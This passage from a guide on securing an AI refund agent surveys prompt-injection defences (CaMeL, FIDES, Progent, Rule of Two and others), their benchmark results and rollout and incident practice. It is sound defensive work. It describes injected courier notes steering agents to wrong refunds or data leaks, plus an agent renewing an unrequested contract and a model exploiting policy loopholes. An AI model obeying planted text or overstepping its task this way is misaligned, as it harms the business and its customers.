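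Layers can also interfere with one another. Chen and colleagues tested 65 single defences and combinations on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A stack of four, which marked text, cleaned it twice and checked actions, stopped every fixed attack but completed only 5% of ordinary tasks. A pair that marked outside text and limited the agent to relevant tools let through 0.4% of attacks and completed 77.5% of tasks, close to the undefended agent's 80%. The pair also used 40% fewer tokens than the undefended agent. When attacks were tailored to each combination, 8% succeeded against each.

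Of the four-layer stack's 38 failed tasks, 30 failed because of how the defences interacted. Keeping a record of where cleaned text came from raised that stack's completion rate from 5% to 35%. In other combinations, a rewriter changed the exact message a user wanted to send, and a checker blocked a correct action because it hadn't received the supporting evidence. Developers should therefore add one layer at a time and rerun both the ordinary tasks and the attacks each time.

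Extra layers may also help less as models improve. Guo and colleagues found that most of the layers they tried barely helped their trained model against fixed attacks, and some made it less robust. When people kept revising their attacks, however, adding a second model to check the replies cut the attacks' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%. Google also combines layers in its Workspace office software and keeps revising them as its own staff and outside testers find new attacks.

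The shop has good reason to use some of these defences. Marking costs almost nothing, a well-trained model needs no extra software, and an action checker lets the agent choose its own steps. Together they can stop most common attacks. But adaptive attacks beat most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested, and one wrong payment can cost the shop more than many blocked attacks would have. In its March 2026 article, OpenAI compares an agent to a human customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so it also uses software to limit how much the worker can refund.

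## Limiting what an agent can do, whatever the model decides

Ordinary software can limit an agent by checking each action against fixed rules before it takes effect. These limits reduce what an attacker can gain by fooling the model, though they don't make the model harder to fool.

### Giving the agent less to misuse

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The payment provider's MCP server might offer tools for issuing refunds, charging cards and changing the shop's bank details. The refund assistant needs only the refund tool, so the harness should leave out the others, and the payment service should reject any request from the assistant to use them. The assistant should also be able to read only the orders of the customer it is serving.

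Credentials can enforce these limits outside the harness. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises against giving agents long-lived or shared passwords and keys. Each task should get a short-lived credential that works for one service and a narrow set of actions. The credential should stay out of the context window so that planted text can't lead the model to reveal it. In the cracked kettle example, the credential might allow refunds on one customer's orders for ten minutes.

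A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network connections an agent can use. It matters most for agents that run shell commands or their own code, because those commands and code can bypass rules that apply only to tool calls. A harness doesn't provide this isolation by itself. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* describes a 2026 experiment that enforced restrictions at a lower level, using seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can reach). The agent ran in a compartment connected only to the functions its task needed. In AgentDojo tests, a tricked model tried 2,095 calls to functions it wasn't connected to, and the kernel blocked them all. That result doesn't cover harmful use of the functions it was connected to.

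Network restrictions limit where data can go. A program that filters the shop's order records needs no internet access, and a web search tool may need to contact only one search provider. But a list of approved destinations can fail if one of them passes data on, and the EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's list.

OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, the payment service should enforce the refund limit, so that a fault in the harness can't remove it. An action may stay within every limit and still be unauthorized. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are permitted, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract.

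### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, goes further by controlling how outside text can influence a permitted action. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison for two models, one that plans and one that reads. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with an example much like this one. A shop employee asks an assistant to find the courier's address in the latest e-mail and send a reminder about tomorrow's collection. The planning model turns the request into a short program:

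```python
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("Find the courier's e-mail address", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Please collect the parcels tomorrow.")
```

CaMeL then handles it as follows:

1. The planning model sees only the employee's request. It has written the whole program before anyone opens the e-mail, so text in the e-mail can't add a step.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the e-mail and records that it came from outside.
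3. The reading model extracts an address from the e-mail. It has no tools, and its output must have the form of an address.
4. The interpreter records that `address` came from the e-mail and is therefore untrusted too.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the rule for `send_email`. If the recipient is on a trusted list, the message goes out. Otherwise the employee has to approve it.

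Steps 4 and 5 fix a weakness in the original two-model design. In that design, planted text could make the reading model return an attacker's address, and the planner's correct program would then send the message there. CaMeL catches this even if the reading model doesn't detect the attack, because it tracks where the address came from.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports these results in a review of such defences. CaMeL's developers showed that it can leak information indirectly, for instance through whether a program stops with an error. It also isn't designed to prevent false summaries that mislead the reader.

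Utility can fall by much more than seven points. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared defenses on AgentDojo, using adapted versions of the published software. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent, described below, let 24 attacks through and completed 59 tasks.

### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES attaches an integrity label and a confidentiality label to each piece of data. In the simplest version, described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the integrity label is trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label is public or secret. A more detailed confidentiality label lists the people allowed to read the data.

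When an agent combines several pieces of data, the result is untrusted if any piece is untrusted. Its permitted readers are the people allowed to read every piece:

R = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Suppose only the shop and Ana may read order 4417, and only the shop and Ben may read order 5120. Once both orders are in the assistant's context, only the shop may read what it writes. The software therefore blocks an e-mail to Ana, even if it contains nothing about Ben, because nobody can be sure which parts of the context influenced the model's words.

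Labels applied this strictly would soon stop most agents, since one outside e-mail makes the whole context untrusted. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), FIDES therefore stores such data in a variable and shows the planning model only its name. If the planner needs something from the variable, a second model, which has no tools, reads it and answers in a fixed format. For the refund assistant, the format could allow just three answers: damaged, missing or wrong item. A planted instruction could then change which of the three the planner received, but it couldn't pass the planner any other text.

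With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same rules, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1. Costa and colleagues also tested FIDES without the rules to measure the effect of hiding data by itself. Its utility was 6.3% lower than the basic agent's, and attacks succeeded against both agents, so hiding data isn't enough unless something also checks the tool calls.

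### Permission rules that change with the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checker between the agent and its tools, without changing the agent's design. Its permissions are rules about tool names and arguments, such as a rule that allows Slack messages only to Alice. The checker is code that compares every call with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then gets an error message and can carry on with the rest of its task.

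Fixed rules suit an agent that always does the same job, but a general assistant needs different permissions for each request. Progent therefore has a language model write the first rules from the user's request and propose changes as the agent gathers more information. Because that model could also be fooled, a logic solver checks whether each proposed change would allow any call that the current rules forbid. Changes that only narrow the permissions take effect at once, while any that widen them must be approved by a person or allowed by a setting chosen beforehand.

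In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an e-mail from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that e-mail. The jobs are to summarize recent messages and post the summary to Slack, so the agent needs approval to use the tools for reading e-mail and posting. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the rules narrow, without approval, to allow posts only to that account. One of the messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the rule-writing model proposes allowing this, the solver detects the wider permission and holds it for approval.

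On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. Only 6% of changes in AgentDojo needed approval, but the protection depends on who approves them. A setting that approves them all removes that part of the protection.

### The Rule of Two as a first check

Before choosing any of these systems, a developer can use Meta's Agents Rule of Two to find designs that need more protection. Meta advises that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate with the outside. If an agent needs all three, its actions should require a person's approval or pass another reliable check.

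An agent can also switch from one pair to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent researches on the open web, then loses its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems.

The refund assistant has all three properties. The shop could split the work so that one session reads the complaint and returns only a reason from the fixed list, while a second session, which never receives free text, looks up the order and issues the refund. This formally satisfies the rule, but the reason still depends on a complaint that may be dishonest. The rule is more useful for finding dangerous combinations than for showing that a design is safe, and Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

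### Rules for the refund assistant

The shop needs three rules. The assistant may refund only a verified customer's own order, never more than the customer paid, and may e-mail only the address on file. A few lines of code inside the tools can enforce them:

```python
# The harness fills in "session" from the shop's login. The model can't set it.

def own_order(session, order_id):
    order = db.find(order_id)
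    if not session.verified or order.customer_id != session.customer_id:
        raise Refused("This order isn't on the customer's account.")
    return order

def refund_order_item(session, order_id, line_number, quantity, reason):
    line = own_order(session, order_id).line(line_number)
    amount = quantity * line.unit_price
    if line.refunded + amount > line.paid:
        raise Refused("No refund made. It would exceed the amount paid.")
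    key = f"{session.case}-{order_id}-{line_number}"
    return payments.refund(line.card, amount, key)

def send_email(session, order_id, text):
    return mail.send(to=own_order(session, order_id).email, text=text)
```

The order lookup should also call `own_order`. The assistant must not have a tool for changing the address on file, or planted text could make it change the address before sending the e-mail.

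Suppose a courier's note in order 4417 tricks the model into trying to refund Ben's $140 coffee machine and e-mail his details to a stranger. Both attempts fail, however the note is worded. The software refuses the refund because Ana is logged in, not Ben. The lookup of Ben's details fails for the same reason, and `send_email` has no argument where the model could put a stranger's address.

Now suppose Ana owns the coffee machine and it arrived in perfect condition. The assistant reads in a planted courier's note that the parcel was crushed and that the depot has the required photograph. It relies on the note and issues a refund. The shop loses $140 because every rule permits the payment: Ana is verified, the order is hers, and the amount is exactly what she paid.

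The code can't detect that the note is false, but the shop can make the decision depend less on notes. If its upload system sets a `photo_received` field when a photograph arrives, the refund tool can require that field for any claim above $100. The false note then has no effect on the photograph rule, although Ana could still upload a picture of someone else's broken machine. A limit on total daily refunds would cap the loss if the same trick worked on many orders. With a $500 limit, fifty such claims in a day would cost the shop at most $500 instead of $7,000.

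### When the tool is right and the argument is wrong

Several studies from August to November 2026 examined attacks that change the inputs an agent gives to a tool, but not which tool it uses. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a bill, and planted text might replace the account number. A rule that only controls whether the agent can make payments would not stop this attack.

In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 144 such cases on top of AgentDojo. Against an undefended agent using Qwen3.6-27B, 93.06% of the attacks succeeded. Marking outside text reduced this to 69.44%. CaMeL, with rules in place, reduced it to 0.69% because it tracks where each argument came from. However, when there was no attack, the agent completed only 43.75% of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 90.28% without it. Their own system, AuthorityFlow, checks whether the source of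 each value has the authority to decide it in the current task. With AuthorityFlow, 9.03% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 82.64% of tasks when there was no attack. AuthorityFlow relies on a second model to trace the values, so it is somewhat less certain than a check in code.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) ties each permission to a source. If the user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a certain bill, the payment tool accepts only an account number from that bill. A model writes these permissions from the user's request before it sees any outside text, and code checks each call against them. With Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, attack success fell from 21.2% to zero, and ordinary utility fell by 2.0 percentage points. In a timed subset of runs, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent, while CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

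*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) instead uses the structure of tool results. Details such as an e-mail's sender or a payment's account number arrive in separate fields, while attackers usually write in free text such as an e-mail's body. The system lets an action go to a destination only if the user named that destination, a tool returned it in one of these fields, or a narrow exception applies. No standard AgentDojo attack reached an attacker's destination. However, the system also deletes suspicious text before the model reads it, and one of its deletion rules matches the benchmark's own attack template, which makes this result less impressive. Attacks from a separately trained attacker model, replayed without adapting them to SPILLWAY, succeeded less than 1% of the time.

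Documents can also legitimately supply arguments for a tool call, such as the identifier of a file the user asked for. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes this from a document that tries to add a recipient or an action. Its system, SARA, lets outside text suggest a call but uses the user's request and earlier approved steps to decide whether the call is authorized. Attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time in four main settings, although SARA uses a model for some of these judgements. The researchers in all four studies tested their own systems, so outside tests may find weaknesses they missed.

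Lim and colleagues also list harms that no check on destinations can prevent, including harmful content sent to a legitimate recipient. For example, the refund assistant can e-mail only the customer, but planted text could still lead it to include a fraudulent link, which would arrive in a genuine message from the shop. Fixed templates, in which the assistant fills in only the item and the reason, would prevent that. The refund tool already leaves few arguments for an attacker to influence, since the software supplies the amount, card and address. The main one left is `reason`, and the false courier's note works through it.

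### How well the rules resist an adapting attacker

Narisetty and colleagues warned that defences of this kind had been validated only on static tests, which had already overstated the strength of many model-based defences. Later in the same work, they note that Progent's developers had tried adaptive attacks on its rule-writing model, and that these attacks succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. But nobody had applied a common, independent adaptive test to all these systems.

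In June 2026, they reported their own small test of Progent on part of AgentDojo. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a weak open-weight model, both as the agent and to write the rules. Over three runs, attack success averaged 25.8% without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then wrote an attack by hand that presented the harmful action as an authorized step, hoping the rule-writing model would allow it. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

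This evidence is encouraging but weak. The disguise probably made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may be due as much to a poor attack as to a good defence. In one of the three environments, no attack succeeded even without Progent, and the researchers did not test attacks that used only permitted actions. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle, though they state these limits plainly.

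*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test. A language model rewrote each attack up to six times, and its only feedback was whether the attack had worked. For each of three AgentDojo environments, the table shows ordinary utility followed by the success rate of the adaptive attacks.

| Model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% / 52.4% | 63.2% / 7.7% | 26.3% / 0.0% |
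| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% / 8.7% | 73.7% / 1.5% | 52.6% / 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% / 34.7% | 57.9% / 3.6% | 28.1% / 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% / 16.5% | 78.9% / 4.6% | 38.6% / 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% / 1.8% | 63.2% / 0.5% | 40.4% / 0.5% |

Both defences resisted attacks far better than most filters. With GPT-4o-mini, one classifier that had stopped every fixed attack let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. The attacker had a small budget and no knowledge of the defence, which made this test milder than Nasr and colleagues', which didn't cover defences of this type. Enforcement in code seems harder to defeat than detection, since the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules permit. Nobody has yet shown how well it resists an attacker with full knowledge and ample resources.

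### What the protection costs

In these tests, Progent reduced utility by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and CaMeL reduced it by 25 to 51. The loss also depends on the task. Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on AgentDyn, whose tasks rely more on instructions the agent finds along the way. There, Progent reduced utility from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 36.7% to 1.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. For many open-ended requests, such as doing everything on a to-do list, Progent allowed only read-only tools, so the agent couldn't finish the job.

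These vague requests are also the most dangerous. Without a defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, and 43.3% when the user specified everything. However, low utility may be avoidable. ROPE, a system from several of the same researchers, accepts sensitive arguments only if it can trace them to the user. With GPT-4o-mini, it kept utility at 43.3% on AgentDyn, while 2.9% of adaptive attacks succeeded.

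Extra model calls add time and expense. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task because a model kept revising the rules. Utility under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. The shop's three rules need no model calls.

Someone has to write the rules and keep them correct, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can. Labels have a similar weakness, because the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

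The refund assistant is easier to restrict than a general office assistant. Its task hardly varies, so a developer can write the rules once and test them like any other code. But the strictest rule, which forbids any payment that depends on untrusted text, would block every refund, because every refund starts with a customer's complaint. The shop has to decide which facts it will accept from a complaint and which must come from its own records. It has to decide this again for each new tool it gives the assistant. With a tool for sending replacements, for example, the delivery address would be another argument that an attacker could change.

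## Releasing an agent and watching it in use

The refund assistant has passed its tests, and the shop's software blocks the worst things it could do. Real customers will still send requests that no tester thought of, so the shop should let the assistant do more in stages and be ready to restrict it again. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, recommends such a phased release. Princeton CITP's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to NIST by Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues, proposes that an agent meet thresholds for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety before it leaves the test environment. Neither document gives figures for a business like the shop, so the thresholds below are illustrative.

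### From recorded cases to unattended refunds

| Stage | What the assistant may do | When to move on | When to go back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | Work through past requests in a copy of the database | At least 95% of 500 decisions are right | Not applicable |
| Suggestions | Draft a decision and an e-mail for an employee to send | Employees who haven't seen the draft reach the same decision in 97% of 300 cases | Agreement falls below 93% in any week |
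| Limited actions | Pay claims of up to $50 alone, within $500 a day | A random check of 300 decisions finds none wrong | A weekly check of 100 finds three wrong, or the assistant does something the rules should have blocked |
| Wider release | Pay claims of up to $150 alone, within $2,000 a day | Not applicable | As above, or daily refunds reach twice their usual total |

Testing on recorded cases puts no customer at risk, but the assistant can't ask a past customer for a missing photograph. The employee who handled the original request may also have been wrong, so someone should review each case where the assistant and the employee disagree. For the second stage, the table compares the drafts with decisions made independently. The share of drafts that employees accept would be misleading, because people tend to defer to a suggestion they have already read.

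Moving from suggestions to limited actions is the riskiest step. Princeton CITP distinguishes augmentation, in which a person reviews the output before it takes effect, from automation, in which nobody does. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody reviews its output.

Any threshold for restricting the assistant again will sometimes be wrong. If 5% of decisions are bad, a weekly check of 100 will find at least three bad ones in 88% of weeks. If only 1% are bad, it will still find three or more in about 8% of weeks, and the shop will restrict an assistant that was working acceptably. That mistake takes some staff time, but this is usually less expensive than a month of wrong refunds. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends restricting permissions automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly,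 so the payment limit can drop to zero at night without waiting for a manager.

### Which actions need a person's approval

The shop's software should decide when a person must approve an action, because a mistaken or manipulated model might decide that no approval is needed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises sorting actions by their possible impact, the likelihood of error and whether anyone can reverse them. Looking up an order needs no approval, but a $140 refund or a customer's third claim in a month might need it. Deleting logs should always require a person's approval.

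The reviewer needs enough information to disagree with the assistant: the exact amount and recipient, the order record, the customer's own words, the photograph and the relevant policy rule. The software should take all of this directly from the shop's systems rather than from the assistant's summary, which may present a planted courier's note as fact.

### Why people approve without reading

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence of carelessness. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less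 careful throughout, but that alone wouldn't explain the decline.

Many users avoid permission requests altogether, starting a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips the checks. Willison agrees that constant requests wear people down, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results for its automatic checker. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

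Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy found that experienced users interrupt more often. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. On Anthropic's developer platform, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, figures that Anthropic considers upper bounds. The company argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, provided that people can monitor the agent and step in. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though the tester experiment supports it.

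Nobody can interrupt a refund that takes two seconds, so a shop whose agent issues refunds needs an employee to approve large ones first. It should also keep the number of approval requests low. If the agent handles 200 refunds a day and sends 5% for approval, an employee has ten to read. The shop can test its reviewers by occasionally adding a fake claim that plainly breaks the refund policy, with the payment disabled, and counting how often someone approves it.

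### What to log and which transcripts to read

To be able to explain a wrong refund, the shop should log the full transcript and the versions of the model, instructions, tool definitions and policy in use. The log should also record every call that the software refused, who approved each payment and how long they took. The harness resends the whole context in every round, so the log should store each message once instead of saving every input in full. The assistant must not be able to edit the log. Because the log contains customers' details, the shop should restrict who can read it and delete old entries on a schedule.

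Anthropic suggests reading a sample of transcripts every week. If 2% of cases contain an error, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one. If 0.5% do, the chance is only 22%. The shop should therefore also read cases that are more likely to contain problems, such as refused tool calls, unusually long runs and refunds just below the approval limit. It should estimate the overall error rate from the random sample alone, because including the other cases would inflate the estimate.

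### What live use reveals and misses

| Method | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Production monitoring | Refunds doubling overnight, or a tool that starts to fail | Whether a particular refund was right |
| A/B test | Which of two versions does better with real customers | The reason for the difference, and rare errors |
| Customer feedback | Problems that nobody expected, with real examples | Overpayments, which customers have little reason to report |
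| Transcript reading | Skipped checks behind a normal-looking result | Anything outside the sample |

Monitoring finds problems only after they have reached customers, so it can't replace testing before release. But it can show that customers have started asking for things the test suite doesn't cover.

In an A/B test, the shop randomly assigns customers to two versions of the assistant and compares the results. Detecting a small difference takes many customers. Suppose the current version resolves 95% of requests correctly and the new one 93%. For an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, the shop needs about 2,200 requests per version. At 1,000 requests a day, split evenly, the test takes about five days. Detecting a doubling in the rate of wrong payments from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500 requests per version, or 47 days, and people would have to judge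 which payments were wrong. A/B tests therefore suit common outcomes, such as how many customers write in again, while rare and expensive errors need spending limits and targeted checks.

### Cost and response time per completed request

The price of a model call is a poor guide to what an agent costs. Suppose one model costs 5 cents per refund request and passes 100 of every 1,000 requests to employees, who handle them at a cost of $3 each. Another model costs 10 cents per request but passes on only 60. For 1,000 requests, the first costs $350, or 35 cents per completed request, and the second costs $280, or 28 cents. Ten wrongly paid refunds of $40 each would add $400, more than either total.

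Anthropic recommends tracking cost, token use and response time on a fixed set of tasks. In live use, a rise in cost might only mean that customers are sending harder requests. The shop should measure response time from the customer's message to the confirmed refund, including any wait for approval. If the assistant takes 20 seconds but one claim in ten waits four hours for an employee, the median is still 20 seconds, so the shop should also track the slowest tenth of requests.

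### Changing the model

A new model can break a working agent even if it scores higher on public benchmarks. The shop may have written instructions to correct the old model's habits, and the new model may follow them too strictly. It may also find loopholes that the old one missed, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the airline's policy. Princeton CITP warns that newer models aren't always more reliable, so an upgrade chosen for accuracy alone could make the assistant less reliable.

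If the provider allows it, the shop should use a fixed model version so that the model changes only when the shop decides. Before switching, it should run both models several times on its own tests, including those for prompt injection, and compare the results task by task. If the old model passes 96 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 97, the new model may have fixed four failures and introduced three. If one of the new failures is paying for the $140 coffee machine without a photograph, the shop shouldn't switch yet.

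Once the new model passes, the shop can try it on recent recorded requests, then on 5% of live ones, keeping the old version ready in case it needs to switch back. Anthropic reports that teams with a good test suite can upgrade in days, while those without one face weeks of testing. Providers eventually retire old models, so the shop will have to upgrade at some point.

### When something goes wrong

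Suppose that on a Saturday the assistant pays twelve invalid claims in an hour, all after reading the same text in couriers' notes. The shop should respond in this order:

1. Block refunds at the payment service. An instruction to the model to stop paying could fail in the same way as its other instructions.
2. Revoke the assistant's credentials. Shutting down the harness doesn't disable an access token that someone has copied.
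3. Save the logs, the notes and the current versions of everything before anyone changes them.
4. Search the logs for every case in which the assistant read that text. Remove the text from the order records and any saved notes, recover what money it can and tell affected customers.
5. Fix the cause, add the case to the regression tests and restart the assistant at an earlier stage of release.

Some of this requires preparation. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises teams to list all of an agent's credentials, map where its data goes, document how it can fail and work out what they can isolate without stopping the business. The shop, for example, could turn off refunds but continue to answer policy questions. It should practise this before it needs to, and employees should know who has the authority to do it.

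In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. They don't treat prompt injection as the primary cause of such an incident, because the agent was following an attacker's instructions. The Saturday payments would therefore be a security incident but not a control incident. The agencies also advise tracking near misses. If the assistant tried to refund another customer's order with no planted text telling it to, and the software blocked the refund, the shop would lose nothing but should still investigate.

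### Official guidance and binding rules

Most official guidance on agent security in late 2026 is advice. An October document from NIST, NSA and CISA contains ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. NIST's AI standards center, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), co-wrote it. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies write that they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the document as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments used for model tests.

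NIST (2026) also released a draft on 9 November that classifies attacks on agents and ways to reduce the damage. It is open for comment until 18 December. NIST is publishing a series on how to identify agents and control their access, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury says NIST's work on agent standards may influence what buyers demand of suppliers and what regulators expect. A customer could make the voluntary advice binding by writing it into a contract.

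The Australian-led guidance is stricter about what agents should do. Its Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. On a strict reading, the refund assistant shouldn't handle refunds, since it reads customers' addresses and moves money. The shop may reasonably decide that small, capped refunds are low-risk, but it would still be going against the advice on sensitive data.

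The shop's legal duties come largely from laws that apply whether or not it uses an agent, such as consumer rights and data protection laws, which vary by country. The EU's AI Act adds binding rules for some AI systems. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information that its chatbot had given a customer. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, so the case doesn't establish that organizations are legally responsible for their agents' output, although Princeton CITP cites it as doing so. Still, a shop would be unwise to assume that it can refuse a refund its assistant has promised.
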